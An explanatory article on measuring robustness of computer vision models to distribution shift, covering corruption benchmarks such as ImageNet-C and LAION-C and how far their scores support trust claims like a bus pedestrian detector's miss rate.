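# Robustness to distribution shift as evidence that a computer vision system can be trusted

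## What a robustness score says and what a trust claim says

Robustness to distribution shift is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working when the data it meets in use differ from its training data. In computer vision, developers often measure it by running a model on blurred, noisy or foggy photographs, or on photographs taken in new places, and reporting how much of its accuracy it keeps. People then treat a good result as a reason to trust the system in a car or a clinic.

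The worry behind such tests is well founded. *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), describes a field study in Thailand of a model that graded retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. The model had matched certified ophthalmologists during development, but in the clinics it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. A test on dim images might well have caught this. It is harder to say whether passing that test would have justified trusting the model, because a robustness score and a claim of trustworthiness are different kinds of statement.

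### How developers train and test a detector

A computer receives an image as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. An image classifier is a function that turns this grid into a label, such as "cat" or "malignant". An object detector draws boxes around parts of the image and gives each box a label and a score. Its developers choose the score above which a box counts as a detection. Both are now usually neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. To train a network, developers collect images that people have labelled correctly. A training algorithm then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with those labels and adjusts the network's numbers to reduce the error.

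Developers randomly split the labelled images into three sets. They fit the network on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings such as how much each training step changes the network, and hold back the test set to estimate accuracy. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that people who use the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it tend to overestimate its accuracy. Strictly, a test set should be used only once. If developers follow this rule and the test set is large, statistics guarantees that the measured accuracy is very probably close to the model's accuracy on further images from the same source.

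The guarantee depends on the last four words. Suppose developers train a pedestrian detector on images from cars in one city in summer. Images held back at random from the same drives are in-distribution (ID). Images from another city in January are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the guarantee does not cover them. Distribution shift is any difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes later, or in how the two sets relate to their labels.

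Fog is an example of covariate shift, in which the images change but the correct label for a given image does not. The figure at the kerb is paler and has less contrast, but the correct label is still "pedestrian". If X is the image and Y is the label, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. The dim retina photographs are another example.

The relation between image and label can also change. For example, labellers might label people on electric scooters "vehicle", and the city might later require the detector to treat them as pedestrians. The camera would record the same images, but the correct label would be different. Freiesleben and Grote give an example from outside vision, a model that predicts COVID-19 from symptoms. In 2020 a dry cough and a loss of smell were clear signs of the disease, but by the end of 2022 the virus had mutated and they were less clear signs. Freiesleben and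 Grote call this "label shift", which they define as a change in the distribution of the thing to be predicted, but it seems better described as a change in what the symptoms indicate. Adding fog to old test images cannot expose such a change, because the tester scores the foggy copies against the old labels.

### Robust in what respect, and to what

*A.I. Robustness* (2022), a literature review, found the notion of robustness "ill-defined", with separate branches of research on attacks and on natural disturbances. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its definition from an international standard. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) describes a robust system as one that can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". This definition doesn't specify which circumstances count or how much performance can drop before a system is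 no longer robust.

Freiesleben and Grote turn those blanks into parts of the definition. Robustness, on their account, is a relation between a target, the thing that should stay stable, and a modifier, the thing that changes. The account also needs a domain, meaning the range of changes under consideration, and a tolerance, meaning how far the target may move. The target is robust to the modifier if no intervention on the modifier within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols:

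for every m in D: d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

Here T is the target, M the modifier, D the domain, d a measure of distance and α the tolerance. The expression do(M = m), from the literature on causation, means that someone sets the modifier to m rather than waiting for it to take that value. Nobody has to carry out the interventions, as long as the target would stay within the tolerance if somebody did.

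Without a named target and a named modifier, "this detector is robust" is neither true nor false. Suppose a detector's miss rate barely changes as fog thickens until visibility is down to 100 metres. Its miss rate (the target) is robust to fog (the modifier) over that domain. If the same camera were mounted half a metre lower on a different vehicle, the miss rate might triple, in which case it is not robust to camera height. A different target may also be less robust to the same fog. The detector may still find everyone while its bounding boxes jitter so much that the braking system misjudges distances. The same detector could therefore be correctly described as robust or fragile, depending on the target and modifier. Claiming robustness to everything doesn't solve this problem. Freiesleben and Grote point out, based on the no-free-lunch theorems, that for any given model there is some deployment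 distribution on which its performance drops.

The definition measures change from a starting point, so a detector that misses one pedestrian in ten in sunshine and one in ten in fog is perfectly robust to fog. Freiesleben and Grote accept this, and remark that if a model does badly on in-distribution data, "robustness is the least of its problems". The definition also counts every condition in the domain equally, so one bad condition is enough to make a model non-robust, however rarely that condition occurs.

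Deciding whether a vehicle may go on the road requires an absolute failure rate, with each condition weighted by how often it occurs. NIST defines *reliability*, separately from robustness, as doing what is required without failure for a stated time and under stated conditions, which is closer to what that decision needs. Published robustness scores fall somewhere between the two ideas. Corruption benchmarks, for instance, apply noise, blur, fog and similar changes to standard test images and typically report averages, but their designers choose the weights rather than basing them on how often each condition occurs on the road.

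### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property, and either can exist without the other. Trust is usually a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. The entry also distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, in which the trusted party is trustworthy. A bus company that has read honest and careful test results may be justified in trusting a detector that later turns out to be dangerous.

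Some philosophers would object to saying that we "trust" a camera. They would say we only rely on objects such as alarm clocks, since we feel disappointed but not betrayed when one breaks. The distinction matters little here, and readers who prefer "rely on" can substitute it.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg (2020) argue that all trust in an AI system is trust that some contract will hold, and that any discussion of trust should make the contract explicit. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they suggest imagining a change in the model's real ability to keep the contract and asking whether the user's trust would change too. In their example, a user trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Good interfaces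 and good models may go together, since both take a large budget, but if the model got worse, the interface would look just as good. The user's trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent.

The same test applies to a robustness score. Suppose a buyer trusts a detector because it scored well on images with digitally added fog, and its performance in real fog then gets worse. If the score would fall too, the buyer's trust depends on how well the detector works in real fog. If the score would stay the same, it is no better a reason for trust than a polished interface. Jacovi and Miller say that trust based on a model's behaviour is in essence "trust in the evaluation scheme". That scheme must meet three conditions: the test data represent what the model will face, the source of the data does not drift much over time, and the metric measures what the contract specifies. High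 accuracy on a test set does not by itself establish any of these.

Official lists of what makes AI trustworthy include much more than reliable performance. NIST's list includes safety, security, accountability, transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness, and the European Commission's guidelines, which Jacovi and Miller tabulate, add legal matters such as fundamental rights and redress. NIST's list may change, because the agency is revising the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which contains it, and in July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other topics. The discussion below covers only reliable performance. NIST treats it as a necessary condition for the rest, but a detector can perform reliably and still be unfair or unlawful.

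### A pedestrian detector and its error budget

Consider a company that wants to fit buses with a camera system that detects pedestrians, and that makes this claim:

> In daylight, dusk, rain and fog, the detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians, with 95% confidence.

This is a trust claim, a statement with a given level of confidence that a particular system, doing a particular task under stated conditions, fails no more often than a stated rate. It is a contract in Jacovi and Miller's sense, with numerical terms. A system's operating conditions are the places, weather, light, equipment and users it is approved for, and here they include the four kinds of light and weather. An encounter is one pedestrian coming within the range at which the bus would need to react, and a miss is an encounter in which the detector does not report that pedestrian in time. The 95% means that if the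 true miss rate were 1 in 10,000 or worse, the testing procedure would wrongly pass the detector at most 5% of the time.

Modelled shifts are changes of conditions that the developers foresaw and tested, such as several densities of fog, several intensities of rain, and the hour around sunset. But the trust claim covers "daylight, dusk, rain and fog", which includes far more conditions than any test set does. Low sun may glare off wet tarmac, a lorry may throw dirty spray on the lens, or somebody may cross the road in an inflatable costume. All of these can happen in daylight, at dusk or in the rain, so the claim covers them. Any that the tests did not represent are unmodelled shifts.

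Let u be the share of encounters that take place in unmodelled conditions, r_m the miss rate in modelled conditions and r_u the miss rate in unmodelled ones. The overall miss rate R is then

R = (1 − u) · r_m + u · r_u

This is a weighted average, and r_m is itself an average over the tested conditions, weighted by how often each occurs on the bus routes. In an illustrative case, r_m is 1 in 20,000, half the allowed miss rate. One encounter in a thousand is unmodelled (u = 0.1%), and in those the detector misses one person in five (r_u = 20%). Out of a million encounters, the 999,000 modelled ones produce about 50 misses and the 1,000 unmodelled ones produce 200. The total is about 250 misses, or 2.5 in 10,000, which is two and a half times the allowed rate even though the detector passed in every condition tested.

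Further improvement in the tested conditions would not be enough to meet the claim. Even with r_m at zero, there would still be 200 misses in a million, twice the limit. If r_m stays where it is, the company would have to reduce u to below about 1 in 4,000 or r_u to about 5%.

The best argument for robustness testing is that it can help with both u and r_u. Once the developers add glare to their tests, and retrain the detector if it does badly, glare moves from the unmodelled part of the sum to the modelled part, so u shrinks. If a detector that copes with many tested disturbances also copes better with untested ones, a good score is indirect evidence that r_u is low. Whether it does cope better is an empirical question that can't be settled by the arithmetic.

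Bad scores are easier to interpret. Suppose r_m were 1 in 5,000 on tests that fairly represent the modelled conditions. Unless more than half of all encounters were unmodelled, the claim would be false even if r_u were zero, because errors in modelled encounters alone would reach the allowed limit. A bad result can therefore refute the claim with one modest assumption, that the tested conditions make up at least half of what the buses meet. Establishing the claim requires both a good result and evidence that u · r_u is very small.

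The 95% covers only the chance variation from sampling modelled encounters, so it does not close the gap either. A company that tested ten times as many of these encounters would estimate r_m more precisely but learn nothing more about u or r_u. Evidence about u and r_u has to come from elsewhere. Engineers combine all the evidence in an assurance case, which is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

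### Why attacks need a separate account

The sum works because conditions such as fog occur at some rate regardless of who is driving, and in principle one can estimate that rate by watching the roads. An adversarial input, one that somebody has chosen or altered to make a model fail, has no such rate. Suppose a certain printed pattern on a jacket makes the detector miss its wearer nine times in ten. Until somebody discovers the pattern, its share of encounters is zero, and years of records will show zero. After the discovery, the people who print the jackets control that share. If r_m is 1 in 20,000 and there are no other unmodelled conditions, the pattern would need to appear in only about one encounter in 18,000 to push the detector over its limit.

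Theorists therefore measure attacks differently. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021), a paper in learning theory, sets out the usual method, which replaces the ordinary error on an example with the maximum error over a predefined set of nearby altered versions. If one altered version in a billion fools the model, the example counts as a failure, even though random noise would almost never produce that version. The measure depends on which alterations an attacker could make, regardless of how often they would occur by chance.

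Official classifications make a similar division. NIST's 2023 list puts adversarial examples under security and resilience, apart from reliability. A draft taxonomy that NIST (2026) released for comment in November sorts attacks on AI systems by criteria such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The bus company must therefore either state that the conditions of its claim exclude deliberate attack, or make a second claim about what an attacker with stated access and resources can achieve.

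## How image corruption benchmarks work and what their scores measure

The bus company can test some modelled shifts by using a computer to add fog or blur to photographs that people have already labelled, then counting how many more mistakes the model makes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known benchmark of this kind, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They built it from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. A classifier picks one of 1,000 labels for each photograph, such as "toucan" or "pelican", and its error rate is the share of photographs it labels wrongly.

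### What ImageNet-C contains

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs for 15 corruptions:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Most of these corruptions have a familiar physical cause. For example, motion blur appears when a camera moves quickly, and frost when ice crystals form on a lens. The program for each corruption has five severity settings, which gives 75 corrupted versions of each ImageNet validation image. Where possible, the programs also vary the result at a given setting, so the fog differs from one image to the next.

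Every corrupted photograph keeps its original label, so the benchmark tests how well a model handles covariate shift. At severity 5, the highest level, the label is sometimes hard to justify from the image. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of an image, leaves out this level because the corruption often hides the object.

Under the benchmark's rules, developers may train a model on ImageNet and any other images they like, but they should not train it on the 15 corruptions, and they should state clearly if they have. Otherwise, a developer could add those corruptions to the training images and get an excellent score that would be no evidence of how the model handles other corruptions. Training on other distortions is allowed. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, including a spatter effect that imitates rain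 or mud on a lens.

### From 75 error rates to one number

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average of the 75 error rates would mostly reflect the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. The corruption error (CE) for a corruption c is

CE_c = (E_1,c + E_2,c + E_3,c + E_4,c + E_5,c) / (A_1,c + A_2,c + A_3,c + A_4,c + A_5,c)

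where E_s,c is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A_s,c is AlexNet's. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

ResNet-50, which researchers still use as a baseline, has a corruption error (CE) of 66 for fog, meaning its error rate is 66% of AlexNet's. AlexNet's average error in fog is 81.9%, so ResNet-50 gets about 54% of the foggy images wrong. Its mean CE (mCE) over all 15 corruptions is 76.7.

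Part of that lead over AlexNet has nothing to do with corruption. ResNet-50 gets 23.9% of clean images wrong and AlexNet 43.5%, so ResNet-50 starts ahead. The relative version of the score subtracts each model's clean error first:

Relative CE_c = Σ_s (E_s,c − E_clean) / Σ_s (A_s,c − A_clean)

JPEG compression raises ResNet-50's error from 23.9% to about 47% and AlexNet's from 43.5% to 60.7%. These rises of roughly 23 and 17 points give ResNet-50 a relative CE of 132, even though its ordinary CE is 77. Its relative mCE, averaged over all the corruptions, is 105.0. ResNet-50 therefore makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption reduces its accuracy slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two. Some larger networks improved on both measures, such as ResNeXt-101, which had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative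 mCE of 80.1.

The relative score, like Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness, measures change from a starting point. A classifier that got 60% of images wrong with or without corruption would have a perfect relative mCE of zero, so the ordinary mCE is more useful to a buyer.

Either average can hide a great deal. Suppose a small benchmark has only two corruptions, and AlexNet's error is 80% on both:

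| | Error in fog | Error in motion blur | CE, fog | CE, motion blur | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 60% | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| Model B | 60% | 20% | 75 | 25 | 50 |

The two models have the same mCE but opposite weaknesses. If 90% of the degraded images on a bus route are foggy and the rest are blurred, model A gets 24% of them wrong and model B gets 56% wrong. A company that compared only mCE would have no reason to prefer either model.

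Hendrycks and Dietterich's formal definition would give these models different scores. They define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over a set of corruptions, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the world. The published score uses equal weights instead, presumably because no single set of frequencies suits every user. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adds a second, less visible weighting. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% on the brightness corruption and 92.3% on impulse noise. Cutting a model's error by ten percentage points therefore lowers its CE by about 18 on brightness but about 11 on impulse noise, so avoiding the same number of mistakes counts 1.6 times as much on brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline would do. That seems right if the aim is only to put the corruptions on a common scale, but a different baseline could reverse the order of two models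 with close scores.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, similarly object that dividing by a reference model builds that model's quirks into the scale. They propose measuring a distortion's difficulty by how far it lowers people's accuracy. When they did this for an existing collection of distorted images, people's answers were not reliably better than chance in 11 of the 65 conditions, which makes a model's score on those images hard to interpret.

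Nobody can convert an mCE into a miss rate for pedestrians. ResNet-50's error rate of about half on foggy images isn't comparable to the 1 miss in 10,000 that the bus company's claim allows, because choosing among 1,000 labels is harder than noticing a person, and the fog programs spread their images evenly over severities that are not equally common. The benchmark is good for comparing models under identical conditions. A company choosing a network to build its detector on can reasonably look at the 15 separate CE values, especially the few for corruptions that resemble conditions on its own routes.

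### Training that resembles the test

Developers can follow the rule against training on a benchmark's corruptions and still defeat its purpose by training on similar images. Most use data augmentation, adding altered copies of the training images so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks with different augmentations and tested them on motion blur, which none of the augmentations included. Geometric changes, such as shifting the picture sideways, helped considerably, while colour changes did not. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and slightly shifted copies overlaid this way look very much like a blurred photograph.

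Mintun and colleagues then measured how closely augmentations resemble corruptions. They passed clean and altered images through a trained network and recorded how each alteration changed the network's internal features on average. To compare an augmentation scheme with a corruption, they sampled 100,000 alterations from the scheme and measured the distance between the corruption's average effect and that of the nearest alteration. They used the nearest one because a network can learn from rare examples, so a scheme helps even if only a few of its alterations resemble the corruption. Across 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations, smaller distances were associated with lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

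Some methods may have scored well on ImageNet-C because their training images resembled the test corruptions. To check, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 least like the originals. They chose severities so that an ordinary network did about equally badly on both sets (58.1% error on ImageNet-C, 57.7% on the new one). Patch Gaussian, a method that adds noise to square patches of the training images, cut the error by 8.8 percentage points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new set. AugMix, which blends several simple image operations, kept more of its advantage, cutting the error by 8.9 points on ImageNet-C and 5.3 on the new set. The strongest combination, DeepAugment with AugMix, cut it by 17.1 and 9.4 points.

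A little over half of the best method's gain carried over to corruptions chosen to be unfamiliar. For the bus company, this is some evidence that training for robustness can lower r_u, the miss rate in unmodelled conditions, but the ImageNet-C score alone may overstate the size of that effect. Mintun and colleagues describe a hypothetical driving system that does well on common benchmarks and fails in glare.

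They also point out that ImageNet-C has a huge number of images but only 15 types of corruption, and the number of types is the relevant sample size for a question about unseen corruptions. These types are not a random sample of the things that can happen to a photograph, so the statistical guarantee for test sets does not apply to them. The choice of types can decide the result. With two of the ten new corruptions removed, the error rates of Patch Gaussian and another method, AutoAugment, were 57.2% and 57.3%, against 57.4% for ordinary training.

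Recent work also shows uneven gains across corruption benchmarks. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that favours the parts of a network whose outputs change least when an image is corrupted. The method lowers ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 72.4 on ImageNet-C, but only from 79.4 to 78.2 on Mintun and colleagues' set of unfamiliar corruptions. For VGG19, an older network, the gain was larger on Mintun and colleagues' set.

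### Why ImageNet-C has aged

In 2019 most of the models that researchers tested had learned only from ImageNet, which consists mainly of clear photographs, so a good score on fog or pixelation had to come from something the model had learned from other pictures. Many current models learn from hundreds of millions of web images with little filtering, and the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found examples from all four groups.

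Scores have improved greatly over the same period. *DINOv3* (2025) lists an ImageNet-C error score of 19.6 for its new vision model with 7 billion parameters, 22.7 for PEcore, 24.1 for the earlier DINOv2 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2. Yang and colleagues report 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, a strong network trained on ImageNet, though the test procedures differ, so the comparison is only rough. The benchmark can still rank modern models differently from clean accuracy. SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv2 on clean ImageNet photographs (89.1% against 87.3%) but clearly worse on the corrupted ones.

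Training a detector on foggy streets should improve its performance in fog, and a fair test will show this as a lower r_m, the miss rate in modelled conditions. That is welcome if the company only wants to know how the detector performs in fog. It is a problem if somebody uses the score as indirect evidence about r_u, the miss rate in unmodelled conditions, because that argument assumes the model coped with something new. If fog was in the training data, coping with fog is no sign that the model will cope with spray on the lens.

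The best experiments on exposure test CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, on drawings and paintings. Researchers also use such images as out-of-distribution tests for models trained on photographs. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that 3.1% of the images in a test set of sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was right on 35% of the sketches with nothing similar in its training data and on up to 69% of those with duplicates.

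CLIP's accuracy on test sketches correlates with how similar they are to its training images. To test whether the similar images caused the accuracy, researchers removed every training image that was closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet image was, about 8.3 million out of 201 million, and retrained CLIP from scratch. Its accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would get about 14%, so close matches to the test images explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

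The same group, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, later found a gap in this argument in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). Removing sketches that resemble the test sketches leaves millions of other drawings from which a model can learn what drawings are like. They estimated that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier experiment's most heavily pruned training set were still drawings, paintings or similar renditions. They trained a classifier to recognise such pictures, used it to select 57 million natural photographs, and trained CLIP on those alone. This model did slightly better on natural photographs than one trained on a random sample of the same size, but on test sets of renditions it was right only 17.8% of the time, against 39.6% for the random-sample model. Most of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to drawings therefore came from having seen drawings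 in training.

The later experiment is the better guide because it removed the whole style from the training data. But neither experiment removed blurred, noisy or foggy photographs, so we still have no measurement of how much of a modern ImageNet-C score comes from training on such images. Given the results for drawings, it is reasonable to suspect that the share is large.

### LAION-C and the search for unfamiliar distortions

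Li and colleagues designed the six distortions in LAION-C to be rare even in web-scale data, reasoning that if the web already contains every realistic corruption, a test of generalisation has to use unrealistic ones. Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with a different picture of similar colour. Vertical Lines redraws the image as short, bent strokes. Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels. Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid, Geometric Shapes covers the image with overlapping figures, and Stickers covers it with small patches cut from other photographs. To make the task manageable for people, Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, and chose 273 images for each. Applying every distortion at five intensities gives about 131,000 distorted images.

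The LAION-C paper gives three pieces of evidence that its images are further from the training data than ImageNet-C's are. The first is its search for corrupted pictures in LAION. The second is that models find LAION-C harder and differ more in their scores on it. The third is the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how different two sets of images are by comparing the statistics of their representations in a neural network. This distance was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Difficulty is the weakest evidence of the three, since an image can be hard just because the distortion has destroyed the object.

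Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H, a large model trained on LAION, on more than 336,000 images with the six distortions applied. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, so the distorted images must contain enough information to identify most of the objects. The experiment also shows how much training on the test distortions can raise a score. ViT-H's average accuracy over all six rose from about 57% to about 88%, well above that of any person or other model in the study, but nothing suggests it would do any better on a seventh distortion.

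Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with the general-purpose systems GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory booth, over 11,400 trials in total. In each trial, the person looked at an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five intensities. EVA-G is the model with the highest overall score.

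| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | ViT-H before fine-tuning | ViT-H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

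Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 83% of pairs of these models, the one with the better ImageNet-C score also has the better LAION-C score. This is probably the best argument for still using ImageNet-C as indirect evidence. However, bigger and generally more accurate models tend to do better on everything, so the correlation may not reflect robustness itself.

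LAION-C's distortions, such as mosaics, are unfamiliar to the model, but a bus won't encounter them on the road, so the benchmark contributes almost nothing to an estimate of r_m. Fog has the opposite limitation, since it is relevant to the road but probably familiar to the model. A company that wants evidence about both road conditions and unfamiliar images will need both kinds of test.

### Matching people without seeing like them

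Averaged over the six distortions, EVA-G scores 67.5%, the best human performances 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. A few years earlier, people had beaten the best models on distorted images by a wide margin. Li and colleagues call the result reassuring and take it to show that the best models now handle unexpected input better, as well as familiar distortions. If they are right, the result supports relying on such models under unmodelled shifts.

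The average again combines two different patterns. EVA-G scores below the best person on Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched, but far above on the other three distortions, two of which cover most of the picture. Li and colleagues suggest that models such as EVA do well on those two because their training included filling in hidden parts of images. If so, a version of Mintun and colleagues' finding applies, and the distortions were less novel than they looked. The evidence is mixed. BEiT-v2, which also learned by filling in hidden patches, does well on Stickers for a model of its size but gets only about 12% on Geometric Shapes.

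Models and people also fail on different images. Li and colleagues measure this with error consistency,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share one would expect by chance given their accuracies. If each is right on 60% of the images, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.18 / 0.48, or about 0.38. A κ of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same images. The values for people and models on LAION-C ran up to roughly 0.4, about the same range as for older and much less accurate models. Xu and colleagues reached a compatible result on a different set of distortions, where no model came close to agreeing with people as well as people agreed with one another.

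At the highest intensity, the Stickers corruption covers about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that some models get the answer from the strip of background that remains, for example by labelling a hidden object a boat because there is water behind it. A pedestrian detector that relied on kerbs and crossings in this way would do well on heavily obscured test images but could miss someone walking along a motorway. Relying on background cues is an example of the wider problem of spurious correlations.

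On a bus with a driver, the difference in errors is partly an advantage, because the driver may notice people the detector misses. But it also means that neither the driver nor the company's engineers can judge by eye which scenes are difficult for the detector, since it may miss a pedestrian who is obvious to everyone on the bus.

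## Whether benchmark scores predict accuracy under real changes of conditions

Researchers have tested whether scores on artificially corrupted images predict accuracy in real conditions by running the same models on both kinds of image, and they have reached different conclusions. If the scores are predictive, using them could save a lot of time and money. A computer can add fog to a photograph in a fraction of a second, whereas a bus company that wants photographs of real fog has to wait for the weather and then pay people to label them.

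### Tests on unaltered photographs

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues call a distribution shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if somebody has modified existing images to test robustness, as in ImageNet-C. ImageNetV2 is an example of a natural shift. Its makers collected new photographs by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Models still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new photographs, although a later analysis attributed much of that drop to bias in how the makers had selected them.

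Other natural tests change the place, the equipment or the weather. iWildCam uses animal photographs from automatic cameras at sites absent from the training data. Camelyon17 uses tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training images, and ACDC uses street scenes photographed at night and in real fog, rain and snow.

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) used real photographs to test the effect of changing one condition at a time. They trained networks to recognise 20 types of business, such as bakeries and pharmacies, from 200,000 Google Street View pictures taken in North America in 2019 with a new camera system. A ResNet-50 got 27.2% of pictures taken under the same conditions wrong. Its error was 28.6% on pictures from the old camera and 27.7% on pictures from 2017, but 56.7% on pictures from France, where shopfronts and buildings look different.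 Adding noise or blur to the North American pictures would not have revealed this weakness.

Most natural tests are less controlled. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes that synthetic datasets give researchers complete control, while real ones may contain unintended shifts. If a detector does badly on foggy photographs from another city, the cause could be the fog or the city. Adding fog to photographs by computer changes nothing else in them.

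### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and tested them on pairs of in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets. They plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. For many pairs, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, usually below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. Models on these pairs usually lost a predictable amount of accuracy under the shift, and the model with higher ID accuracy usually had higher OOD accuracy too.

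The line is straightest after a change of scale called the probit transform. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so models bunch up near the top of an ordinary axis. The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, stretches the ends of the axis. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so an accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset

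R² measures how closely points follow a line, and a perfect fit scores 1. Miller and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on the original test images against their accuracy under changed conditions. R² was 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region of the world. It was 0.990 when computer-generated fog was added to CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures.

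Taori and colleagues use such a line as a baseline. They define a model's effective robustness as

ρ = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

where β is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for ordinary models with the same ID accuracy. They give an example of two models, to which one can add an illustrative line with slope 0.8 and offset −0.3.

| | ID accuracy | Line's prediction for OOD | Actual OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
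|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | about 65% | 75% | about +10 points |
| Model B | 90% | about 77% | 76% | about −1 point |

For model A, Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84, so the line gives 0.8 × 0.84 − 0.3 = 0.37, which corresponds to a predicted OOD accuracy of Φ(0.37), or about 0.65. Model A is far above the line and model B just below it, yet B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images. Researchers can use effective robustness to check whether a training method does more than raise ordinary accuracy, but a buyer who expects the shifted conditions needs the OOD accuracy itself.

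### Why there is a line, and where it breaks

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how a line can arise. In their model, each image is a point in d-dimensional space, and the two classes form round clouds with centres at μ and −μ and spread σ. A linear classifier divides the space with a flat boundary. Its accuracy is Φ(s), where s is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by σ.

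Suppose the shift multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed beforehand, so this movement barely changes the distance to the boundary. Every classifier's s therefore becomes roughly (α/γ) × s. On the probit scale, plotting accuracy after the shift against accuracy before it gives roughly a straight line with slope α/γ, and departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

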